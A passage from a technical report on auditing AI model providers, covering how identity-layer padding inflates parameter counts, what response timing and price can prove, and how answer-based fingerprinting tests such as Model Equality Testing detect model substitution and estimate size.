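In the version with zero gates, the count was 36 both before and after further training. It stayed at 36 even in a run that made the model much worse at predicting its original type of text, raising perplexity from 25.9 to about 126. In the version with zero output matrices, the count rose from 0 to 36. When Lok permanently silenced a quarter of the new layers, the count fell to 27.

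A high count doesn't guarantee good performance, as the ruined run shows. The count also doesn't measure how useful the 604 million parameters are, because a count over 36 gates can never exceed 36. The initial 0 is misleading too, since a small change to one of the zero output matrices would immediately affect the model's output. Lok's safer, general conclusion is that the number of added parameters is only an upper limit on the number of new ways small changes to them can alter the output.

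### Repeating trained layers

Repeating trained layers, unlike adding identity layers, changes a model's answers and can improve them without new parameters or training. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with a fine-tuned version of the 80-layer Qwen2-72B. Ng had tested thousands of ways to run part of Qwen2-72B twice, scoring each on a few difficult arithmetic questions and a test of emotional understanding. The best one repeated seven layers near the middle.

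The modified model reached first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models. Its score on hard mathematics problems rose by 8%, from about 36 to 39, and its score on multi-step reasoning by 18%, from about 20 to 24. Its score for following instructions fell by 2%. Ng hadn't used any of these benchmarks to choose the layers, so the gains are unlikely to come from tuning that choice to the benchmarks.

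The model's nominal size rose from 72 to 78 billion parameters, but the extra 6 billion were exact copies of existing ones. Ng stored each repeated layer only once during the experiments, so the GPU held no more weights than before. Anyone describing such a model should say whether the parameter count includes the copies.

Repeating a single layer almost always made Qwen2-72B worse, which led Ng to suggest that the middle layers work together as units. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* describes a later experiment with Qwen3.5-27B that complicates this idea. Repeating only layer 33 raised the emotional-understanding score by 0.09, from a baseline of roughly 0.7, and the arithmetic score by 0.02.

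### Steps that must follow one another

The computational depth of a model is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If attention and the feed-forward part count as one step each, Llama 3.1 8B has 64 steps per token. The padded model is described as having 128, but the function it computes needs at most 64, because the original model computes the same function in 64.

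Depth limits what a model can compute in one pass. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that small transformers of different depths, trained on the same data, spread the same computation across however many layers they had, but performed worse below a certain minimum depth. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen models, where the layers of a shallow and a deep model matched best at the same relative depth.

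Unlike identity layers, generated tokens add steps. Within a single pass, information only moves up through the layers, even when attention carries it from one token to another. The final layer's result can return to the first layer only as a generated token, which becomes the input to the next pass. If Llama 3.1 8B writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs 1,000 passes, and each can build on the results of the previous ones. Each token carries only 17 bits at most, because it is chosen from 128,256 possibilities, but together the passes allow a chain of up to 64,000 steps.

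Hu and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same architecture, and their results fit this account. The reasoning models didn't use more of their layers for each token, so their advantage on hard problems probably came from writing longer chains of reasoning. But not every generated token adds a useful step, and a model can fill its answer with repetition.

Padding layers that are executed nearly double the minimum time per token on a single GPU. The original model can therefore produce almost two tokens in the time the padded model takes to produce one, and its second pass can use the results of the first.

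## What speed and cost still prove when padding is possible

Executed padding nearly doubles the minimum time per token, so slow output is not reliable evidence that a model is large. Output too fast for a model of a given size is still evidence against that size, because padding only adds time.

- Argument from a fast answer: a model of the claimed size needs at least a certain time per token on known hardware. This answer came faster, so the server used a smaller model.
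- Argument from a slow answer: large models are slow and expensive to run. This answer was slow or expensive, so the server used a large model.

If large models are always slow, a fast answer proves that the model isn't large. A slow answer doesn't prove that the model is large, because a small model is also slow on an old GPU, on a busy server, or on a server that waits before it replies.

Padding can add to the server's work but never reduces it. Suppose a provider claims to run a dense 15-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision on one H100, and tokens arrive every 5 milliseconds. The server can't have read 29.0 gigabytes of weights for each token, whatever those weights contain. If the provider lists 64 layers but skips 32 of them, it is still true that the server used fewer parameters than listed. Speed limits how many parameters the server can use for the answer, regardless of how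 many are stored in a file.

With executed padding, the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes as long to run as a real 15-billion-parameter model. An observer who inferred 15 billion parameters from its speed would be right about the nominal count, but could not tell from timing that 32 of the 64 layers do nothing.

### How a large model can be fast

If reading the weights is the bottleneck, a measured time per token *t* limits the number of parameters:

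parameters used per token ≤ *t* × *B* × *k* ÷ *p*

where *B* is the server's total memory bandwidth, *k* the speed-up from speculative decoding and *p* the number of bytes per parameter. An outsider usually knows only *t*, so the limit has to allow for the fastest server the provider could plausibly have.

Hardware makes the largest difference. Cerebras announced that its chips ran Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, or about 1.03 milliseconds per token. That is more than four times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter model could run on one H100. A provider can also greatly reduce the time per token by using several ordinary GPUs. By Erdil's simple formula, the minimum for the 64-layer, 15-billion-parameter model falls from 8.6 milliseconds on one H100 to about 2.0 on ten.

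Speculative decoding lets the server produce several tokens for each pass of the large model. Erdil gives the average time per token as

(1 − *a*) × (*t*₁ + *n* × *t*₂) ÷ (1 − *a*ⁿ)

where *t*₁ is the time for one pass of the large model, *t*₂ the time for one pass of the small drafting model, *n* the number of drafted tokens and *a* the chance that the large model accepts each one. Llama 3.2 1B, with 1.24 billion parameters, could draft a token in 0.74 milliseconds on an H100. With seven drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, a real 15-billion-parameter model would then need about 3.5 milliseconds per token. This is less than the 4.5 milliseconds that the 8-billion-parameter model needs without speculative decoding, so an auditor who forgot about the technique would wrongly accuse an honest provider.

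The table shows how quickly the limit loosens for a measured time of 3 milliseconds per token.

| Assumed server | Most parameters it could use per token |
|---|---|
| One H100, 16-bit weights, no speculative decoding | 5.0 billion |
| One H100, 8-bit weights, no speculative decoding | 10 billion |
| One H100, 8-bit weights, speculative decoding (2.5 times faster) | 25 billion |
| One Rubin GPU, 8-bit weights, speculative decoding (2.5 times faster) | 123 billion |

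A claim of 15 billion parameters fails under the assumptions in the first two rows and survives under the others.

A fast answer limits a model's active parameter count, but it limits the total only if the provider has also claimed that the model is dense. For a single request on one H100, the mixture of experts Qwen3-30B-A3B has to read only about 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters, which takes at least 2.0 milliseconds. A dense model of the same total size would need at least 18 milliseconds. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports a similar gap in practice. On a typical task of 500 texts, Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 5 minutes and the dense Gemma 4 31B took about 29.

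An auditor can avoid the problem of speculative decoding by timing prefill, which the technique doesn't speed up. For a new prompt of 10,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 0.17 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, and 0.33 seconds for the 15-billion-parameter model. But network delays and queues easily hide a difference that small. *Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, a Korean-language comparison by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists times to first token for prompts of this length. All six providers with data took between 0.7 and 1.0 seconds. They all advertised the 8-billion-parameter model, but none was fast enough to rule out a 15-billion-parameter one.

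### Three hypotheses and one measurement

Suppose a provider sells a dense model with 15 billion parameters and 64 layers. A customer considers three possibilities and gives each a probability before measuring anything:

- an honest model of that size, in which every layer does useful work: 0.90
- the plain 8-billion-parameter model: 0.05
- the 8-billion-parameter model with executed padding: 0.05

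The customer then measures 8.6 milliseconds per token. To update the probabilities, the customer multiplies each one by its likelihood (the probability of that measurement if the hypothesis were true), then divides each product by the sum of all three.

First assume that the customer knows the serving conditions: one H100, 16-bit weights, one user, a short context, no speculative decoding, and a server that runs near its maximum speed and doesn't wait. The plain small model should then take about 4.5 milliseconds, so its likelihood is practically zero. The honest model and the padded one both take about 8.6 milliseconds, so they have the same likelihood. The probability of the honest model becomes

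0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.947

and that of the padded model becomes 0.053. The honest model was 18 times as probable as the padded one before the measurement, and it still is. More precise timing wouldn't change this ratio.

A measurement of 4.5 milliseconds would have been far more informative, because neither the honest nor the padded model can run that fast under these conditions. The probability that the model is the plain small one would have risen from 0.05 to almost 1.

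The value of the 8.6-millisecond result depends on how much the customer suspected a plain substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, almost half the tested reseller endpoints failed a fingerprint test. A customer of one of those resellers might start with probabilities of 0.50 for the honest model, 0.45 for the plain small one and 0.05 for the padded one. The same measurement would then raise the honest model's probability to 0.91. Timing can therefore help detect plain substitution, the common fraud, even though it can't detect padding.

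### The same measurement on an unknown server

Customers rarely know the serving conditions. Artificial Analysis lists output speeds from 24 to 665 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 41 to 1.5 milliseconds per token. The slowest service uses 8-bit weights, which should make it faster, so something other than the model must account for its low speed.

These speeds remove the need to assume a known server. The times for the six providers with speed data centre on about 9.4 milliseconds on a logarithmic scale. If the times follow a bell curve on that scale, about two-thirds of services fall between 2.6 and 33 milliseconds. A model with 15 billion parameters, padded or not, should take about 1.93 times as long on the same servers, so its times centre on 18 milliseconds.

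| Measured time | Serving conditions | Honest 15 billion | Plain 8 billion | Padded 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8.6 ms | known | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 4.5 ms | known | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8.6 ms | unknown | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4.5 ms | unknown | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 ms | unknown | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

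If the server is unknown, a time of 8.6 milliseconds slightly lowers the probability of the honest model, because it is more typical of a model with 8 billion parameters than one with 15 billion. Even a time of 1.5 milliseconds only doubles the probability of the plain small model. Six services are a small sample, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact curve, because the two sizes differ in speed by a factor of less than two, while services running the same model differ by a factor of almost 28.

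Repeating the measurement a thousand times would not help much either. It would reduce the random error in the customer's estimate of the server's speed, but the customer would still not know what hardware the server has or how many other users it is handling.

### What timing estimators would report

Executed padding would roughly double the depth estimated by NightVision, Ellis and colleagues' method, because the method relies on the time spent on attention, and the server also has to compute attention in the 32 identity layers. The estimated hidden dimension would not change, because padding leaves the output probabilities the same. With perfect measurements, the method would estimate 64 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 15.0 billion parameters.

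This is a deduction from the equations, not a reported experiment. Ellis and colleagues tested only ordinary trained models.

A seller could also distort NightVision's estimate by choosing a different kind of padding. NightVision would mostly miss an added layer with only a feed-forward part, which has 176 million parameters, because the layer has no attention. It would count an attention-only layer, which has 42 million parameters, as a full layer of 218 million. Adding 32 attention-only layers would bring the model to 9.4 billion parameters but raise the estimate to 15.0 billion.

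Other estimators would exaggerate the effect of padding. Under the square-root rule, a model that takes twice as long per token is estimated to be four times as large. On a cluster where both models run at their fastest, padding increases the time per token from about 1.0 to 2.0 milliseconds. An observer who applied the rule to the padded model would estimate about 31 billion parameters, twice its nominal size and four times the original's size. If the provider also passed the extra running cost on to customers, the 2026 price curve fitted by Premoli and colleagues would give a similar overestimate.

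If the server skipped the padding layers, NightVision would still estimate 32 layers, contradicting a published description of 64. To hide the contradiction, the server would have to delay its answers by an amount that grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a constant delay doesn't change NightVision's estimate. Such a delay is easy to program, since the server can measure each prompt's length.

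### Why anyone would pad a model

One objection to the padding scenario is that a dishonest provider wants to save money, and running padding layers costs money. Research on model substitution mostly assumes that the substitute is cheaper to run. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) lists smaller and quantised models as examples. *API-TAIL* adds older releases, sparser models of the same family and models from other families. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who replaces Llama 3.1 405B with the 70B version to save GPU memory and computation.

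In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) define what they audit partly by profit. They leave out changes to temperature and reasoning effort because these bring a reseller no extra profit when customers pay per token. By the same test, executed padding would hardly be worth auditing at a reseller, because it costs as much to run as a real model of the padded size, and the reseller could save more by serving the small model without padding.

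The objection is weaker for a developer who profits from a reputation for building large models. Padding saves such a developer the cost of training a larger model, and the extra running cost is small at first. With the batch of 64 users described earlier, padding adds about $0.06 per million output tokens, so a start-up that generated a billion tokens in demonstrations would pay about $60 more. That is very little if the larger parameter count impresses an investor or meets a contract's minimum size. A large parameter count costs even less if nobody needs the model to work, as with the all-zero Leviathan.

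Skipped padding costs the seller nothing to run, but on a known server the model's time of 4.5 milliseconds per token would reveal that the padding is being skipped. The seller can hide this by delaying each token by another 4.1 milliseconds, during which the GPU can serve other customers.

The delay can even save money. With 105 simultaneous users who each have 1,000 tokens of context, the plain 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 takes about 8.6 milliseconds per token, the same as the 15-billion-parameter model with a single user. At $2 an hour for the GPU, the smaller model then costs less than $0.05 per million output tokens, compared with $4.80 for the larger one. An honest provider of the small model might choose this batch size just to save money.

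A seller who only needs to fake response times therefore has no reason to execute padding. Executing it makes sense only if somebody may check the computation itself, for instance through a cryptographic proof that the server ran every listed layer. Cai and colleagues also warn that providers might recognise benchmark queries and treat them differently. A seller could similarly execute the padding only for suspected audits, which would keep the average cost close to that of the small model.

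### What an auditor can do with a clock and a bill

An auditor who can measure only response time can sometimes refute a claim about a model's size but can't confirm one. The most useful preparation is to have the provider state the hardware, the number of chips, the numerical precision and any use of speculative decoding, so that the auditor can calculate a minimum time for the claimed model. If an answer comes faster than that, either the claim about the model or one of the claims about the server is false. A slower answer supports the claim only against faster alternatives, and only if the auditor can be sure that the server wasn't waiting.

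The fastest responses are the most informative, because queues and network problems only add time. If a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model, an average over many responses could hide the few that are too fast for the claimed model. The auditor should time each complete answer instead of the gaps between tokens, since a server or network can hold several tokens back and release them together. Every prompt should also be new, so the server can't reuse earlier work.

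The auditor also has to record which type of service each request received. Anthropic's responses include a field that gives the speed setting used. A request for fast mode on the older Claude Opus 4.6 can succeed but run at standard speed, and an auditor who didn't read the field might wrongly suspect a different model. The provider reports this field itself, so it doesn't help against a dishonest provider.

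Changes in latency over time are weak evidence too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed services for open models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a routing service where some of the researchers work. Several models had a shorter time to first token at the end of the quarter than in their first week. The researchers attribute this to providers improving their systems after launch.

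Price is even weaker evidence of a model's size than speed is. Li and colleagues found that most providers charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, although their speeds varied widely. A reseller that copies the official price would charge the same whether it ran the advertised model or a smaller one.

Prices often differ for the same model. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists average costs from $0.07 to $0.76 per benchmark task across 15 providers, and average times from 0.9 to 86 minutes. Running costs also vary by chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared two chips running this model at 78 tokens per second for each user, and a million tokens cost about $0.01 on Nvidia's GB200 system and $0.10 on AMD's MI325X.

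A company can also change its price for commercial reasons. According to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%*, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 reasoning model to be more competitive. On Premoli and colleagues' price curve for 2025, the cut would correspond to a roughly 125-fold reduction in model size.

A price below the lowest possible cost of running the claimed model could in principle refute the claim, as a very fast answer could. But that cost is tiny for models of this size. In very large batches with short contexts, a 15-billion-parameter model costs about $0.016 per million output tokens on an H100 at $2 an hour. DeepInfra, one of the cheapest providers, charges $0.04 for output from Llama 3.1 8B, which would still cover the minimum cost of running a model almost twice as large. Even a price below the minimum wouldn't prove much, because a provider may have cheaper hardware or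 accept a loss. For example, Artificial Analysis lists Cloudflare's price for Llama 3.1 8B as $0.00.

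## What a model's answers reveal about its identity and size

The text of an answer is usually better evidence of which model produced it than the answer's speed or price, because separately trained models tend to use different words even when they agree on the facts. The conclusions an auditor can draw from the text depend on the definition of "the same model".

### Weights, function and lineage

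Two models can be the same in any of these senses:

- Weights: their files contain the same numbers in the same arrangement.
- Function: after any text, they give every possible next token the same probability.
- Lineage: one descends from the other, or both descend from the same trained weights.

The padded Llama 3.1 8B has a different file from the original, but the same function and the same lineage.

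| Compared with Llama 3.1 8B | Same weights | Same function | Same lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded version | no | yes | yes |
| 8-bit version | no | nearly | yes |
| Version fine-tuned on legal texts | no | no | yes |
| Separately trained model with the same layer shapes | no | no | no |

A customer who wants the advertised answers needs the served model to compute the same function as the claimed one. A company that suspects a competitor of building on its model needs evidence of lineage. Verifying a parameter count requires the weights, because models with the same function and lineage can have files of very different sizes.

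A test for one sense of model identity can fail for another. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a fingerprint that proves where a model came from should survive fine-tuning, while an audit of a service should detect it.

### Model Equality Testing, step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a service computes the same function as a trusted copy of the model it claims to run.

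1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference model and ten from the service, or 250 from each. Both pick their tokens at random according to their probabilities, and answers have at most 50 tokens.
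3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. The program calculates a distance: the average similarity of two reference answers, plus the average similarity of two service answers, minus twice the average similarity of one answer from each.
5. To learn how large a distance chance alone would produce, the auditor repeats the calculation 1,000 times, drawing both sets of answers from the reference model. If fewer than 5% of these distances are as large as the observed one, the auditor concludes that the service's answers follow a different distribution.

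Suppose every answer is one word long. The reference model answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the service gives each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two service answers with probability 0.50, and one answer from each with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the service also answered "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, the distance would be zero.

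Counting matches position by position makes the test efficient, because two long answers are rarely identical but often share some tokens. However, the test can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" equally often. Each word is equally common at each position, so the distance is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

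This weakness mattered little for the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% for models that were quantised or watermarked. A watermark slightly biases a model's word choice so that the provider can later recognise its text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on computer code more than half the time after only 42 steps, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

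By contrast, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 8-bit versions of four models from individual answers, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Converting a model to 8-bit changes its answers too little to be detected from a single one.

### The audit of 31 Llama services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies advertised as serving one of four Llama models. To avoid false accusations, they failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit reference model, at a 1% significance level, in at least half of ten repetitions.

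Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1.

A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which might suggest a different model. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference model's, and a change in the sampling settings could cause that without any change in the weights. In one example, all three of Perplexity's sampled answers gave a book the same publisher and year, while the reference model named different ones.

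Passing isn't proof of equality either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, and all of its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

Tests of this kind can also reject an honest provider's model if the provider adds its own instructions before the customer's prompt. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which such instructions led Model Equality Testing to reject genuine models 67% of the time.

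### One answer per prompt

Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one answer from the service for each prompt, because it gets most of its information from the reference model. The auditor runs that model locally to generate many answers to the same prompt. A program then scores every answer by how unlikely it is under the reference model. It looks up each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

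The program then calculates what fraction of the reference answers score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the two models have the same function, the service's answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures any unevenness as

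*ω*² = 1 ÷ (12*n*) + the sum over *i* of ((2*i* − 1) ÷ (2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ the *i*-th smallest fraction. With four prompts and evenly spaced fractions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, *ω*² is 0.02. If all four fractions are 0.125, because the service's answers are consistently less surprising than the reference model's, it is 0.90.

Zhu and colleagues report that their test has more statistical power than Model Equality Testing for the same number of requests in every setting they tried, including quantisation, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and complete replacement. However, the auditor needs the reference model's token probabilities, so the method works only for models with downloadable weights. Added instructions also cause problems for this test, which rejected genuine models 53% of the time in the experiment that Parikh cites.

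### Random numbers as fingerprints

For a closed model, an auditor can use answers from the developer's own service as the reference. Short answers keep this cheap. Requests for something random work especially well because language models give biased answers to them, and the bias differs from model to model.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things such as a random number, a colour, an animal or a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each question 30 times. In the median case, a model gave its favourite answer 71% of the time. Bruckner then matched models by how often each answer appeared. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the threshold that made the two error rates equal rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates were 10.6%.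 The whole survey cost $34.44.

IRIS, the method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompts a model for random digits or strings and passes 179 features of each answer to a classifier. Its main novelty is that, before contacting the suspect service, the auditor works out how many requests are necessary. To do this, Zhang and colleagues measure how quickly the error rate on known models falls as requests are added. For example, if the error rate is 20% with one request and halves with each additional one, six requests bring it below 1%. The actual method adds a safety margin.

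IRIS can also estimate what share of requests a service sends to a substitute. Suppose that 5% of the claimed model's answers look untypical of it, compared with 45% of the substitute's. If 17% of the service's answers look untypical, the substitute's share is

(0.17 − 0.05) ÷ (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.30.

In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected a substitute model with a 30% share 85% of the time on average, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough in the pilot measurements. When the substitute was a known candidate, the estimated share was accurate to within 4 percentage points.

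The newest of these tests, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, uses five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times, and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. It had high detection rates across 240 pairs of claimed and substituted models. But changing the instructions or sampling settings could also trigger a rejection, and the researchers stress that the test measures an endpoint's behaviour, not its weights.

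### Forty questions

Parikh's method identifies a model from its answers to questions such as "Name a sound". Many models give the same popular answers, so the unusual ones are the most informative. Parikh asked each of 94 models 96 such questions, usually eight times each, and counted the answers. The probability that a model gives a particular answer is then estimated as

(times the model gave that answer + 0.1) ÷ (all its answers to the question + 0.1 × *V*)

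where *V* is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The 0.1 ensures that an answer the model has never given still has a small probability. Suppose that one model answered "petrichor" to "Name a smell" in five of six samples, and another never did. If an unknown model answers "petrichor", that single word makes the first model 5.1 ÷ 0.1 = 51 times more likely relative to the second. The method multiplies these probabilities over all the questions and picks the model with the highest result.

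The method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, using one answer to each of 40 questions. Random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. Placing a short instruction before the question lowered the method's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The audit cost $7.20. In 92 cases, the best match was the claimed model. The other four were:

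| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | a different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | probably Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | unresolved |

In the first case, other evidence supports the fingerprint. The endpoint identified itself as Gemma 4, and the token counts it billed for each message matched those from Gemma 4's tokenizer. The Mistral case shows why accusations shouldn't be hasty, because that endpoint belongs to Mistral itself.

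Parikh found that 96% of these endpoints matched the claimed model best, while over a third of Gao and colleagues' endpoints failed their test. The two studies used different tests and covered different providers and dates. Parikh looked for the closest match among 94 known models, and a quantised Llama is still closer to Llama than to any other model. When Parikh tested whether each endpoint gave the same distribution of answers as other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed, and 18 of those still matched the claimed model best. IRIS found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Substituting a different model therefore seems rare in Parikh's sample, while small differences in function are common.

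### Why answers can't reveal padding

None of these tests can distinguish a padded model from its original, and neither can any future test that uses only answers. Suppose that an auditor sends as many prompts as desired and chooses each one after reading the earlier answers. Let *x*ᵢ be the *i*-th prompt, including any earlier conversation that the model sees, and *y*ᵢ the answer. The probability of a particular series of prompts and answers is the product, over all *i*, of

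(probability that the auditor chooses *x*ᵢ, given the earlier prompts and answers) × (probability that the model answers *y*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ).

The first factor depends only on the auditor. The second is the same for both models, because padding doesn't change any token's probability. Each possible series therefore has the same probability under both models.

The auditor's verdict depends only on this series, so the auditor says "padded" with the same probability *v* whichever model is answering. If a coin toss decided which model to serve, the probability of a correct verdict is

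½ × *v* + ½ × (1 − *v*) = ½

which is no better than guessing. More prompts don't help, and neither would seeing the scores of all 128,256 tokens, since those are also identical.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and the same sampling settings and instructions for both models. On real machines, rounding could very occasionally change a word. An auditor couldn't attribute that change to padding, because switching servers can have the same effect.

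### What answers can still expose

If a provider sells a padded model as a different, well-known large model, its answers can show that the claim is false. Suppose a provider pads Llama 3.1 8B to 70 billion parameters and sells it as Llama 3.1 70B. Model Equality Testing distinguished the genuine 8-billion and 70-billion versions with 75% power, so it would also detect the padded model 75% of the time. If an auditor ran the test three times with fresh prompts and required at least two rejections, the power would rise to about 84% and the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.7%, provided the three results are independent.

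Detection would be easier if the provider claimed a model from a different family. In the same experiments, the test detected every swap among 13 models except those within the Llama family.

If the provider invents a new name instead, the auditor has no reference model but can look for a known model that answers in the same way. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Parikh found that its answers were by far the closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, whose own closest match was Palmyra X5. In Bruckner's data, the two models' answers were as close as two halves of a single model's answers typically are. Parikh notes that this similarity doesn't prove that one model derives from the other. A padded Llama under a new name would match its original even more closely, because the two models' answer distributions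 would be identical.

Shared mistakes are further evidence of lineage. Li took pairs of models, looked at obscure facts that both got wrong, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, while the median for models from different companies was zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer in 89% of cases, though that comparison used only nine questions. The result fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update with further training. Training on another model's output can also produce shared mistakes. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as several unrelated models 36% to 50% of the time, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text from a mixture of models.

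### Timing fingerprints

The proof above covers what a model writes but not when the text arrives. Alhazbi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the timing of a model's output could identify it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests this idea on encrypted network traffic. The researchers couldn't read the answers, but they could measure the number, size, duration and spacing of the bursts of data. For a fixed prompt, these features reliably distinguished the tested models.

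The measurements can't separate the time a model takes to generate a token from delays caused by the server or by how it packages data. The timing also varies with the kind of prompt. An auditor therefore needs streamed answers, the same prompt for every model, and labelled timing recordings of each candidate under the same serving conditions. To recognise padding layers that the model actually runs, the auditor would need recordings of the original and padded models on the same hardware under the same load. A provider of a padded model is unlikely to offer the original for comparison.

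### Why stored facts need parameters

The tests described so far reveal little about size. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of 13 models, models from the same family gave more similar answers than models of the same size. Estimating size requires a feature of the answers that depends on the number of parameters, and the best candidate is how much the model has memorized.

A model can't recite an unpredictable fact unless it has stored it. If each parameter stores *b* bits, *N* parameters can store at most *b* × *N* bits. A model that knows *F* unrelated facts of *k* bits each therefore needs

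*N* ≥ *k* × *F* ÷ *b*.

Storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits if every year from 1500 to 2025 is equally likely. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs at least 4.5 billion parameters to store a billion such facts.

Estimates of *b* differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with 8-bit weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random data, which they could only memorise, and found about 3.6 bits. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78 bits for a family of very small models. In each study, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but *b* evidently depends on the model, the data and the training.

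These are measurements of what models achieved, not proven maximums. The only certain limit for 16-bit weights is 16 bits per parameter. Using that limit would lower the minimum in the example from 4.5 billion parameters to 0.56 billion.

The strict bound is also too low to be useful for a test of practical length. A model that correctly answered 1,400 questions worth 9 bits each would demonstrate 12,600 bits of knowledge, which proves only that it has at least 6,300 parameters if each stores 2 bits. A realistic estimate has to assume that the questions are a fair sample of everything the model knows, and then compare its score with those of models whose size is public.

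### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li did this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a university or museum was founded or a bridge was built. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Six models of increasing size determine the tiers. For instance, a question is in the fourth tier if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't.

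In the current version of the study, a model's score *A* is its average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li fitted a straight line,

*A* = *α* × log₁₀(*N*) + *β*,

to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores, and a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate a closed model's size, Li reads the line backwards.

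When Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explains 67% of the variation in knowledge-test scores, compared with 41% for the active count. Knowledge tests therefore complement speed measurements, which mostly depend on the active parameters.

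Size estimates based on this line depend heavily on the details of the scoring, because a difference of 4.8 percentage points in score doubles or halves the estimate.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside readers, whom Li credits as Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the analysis and found two problems.

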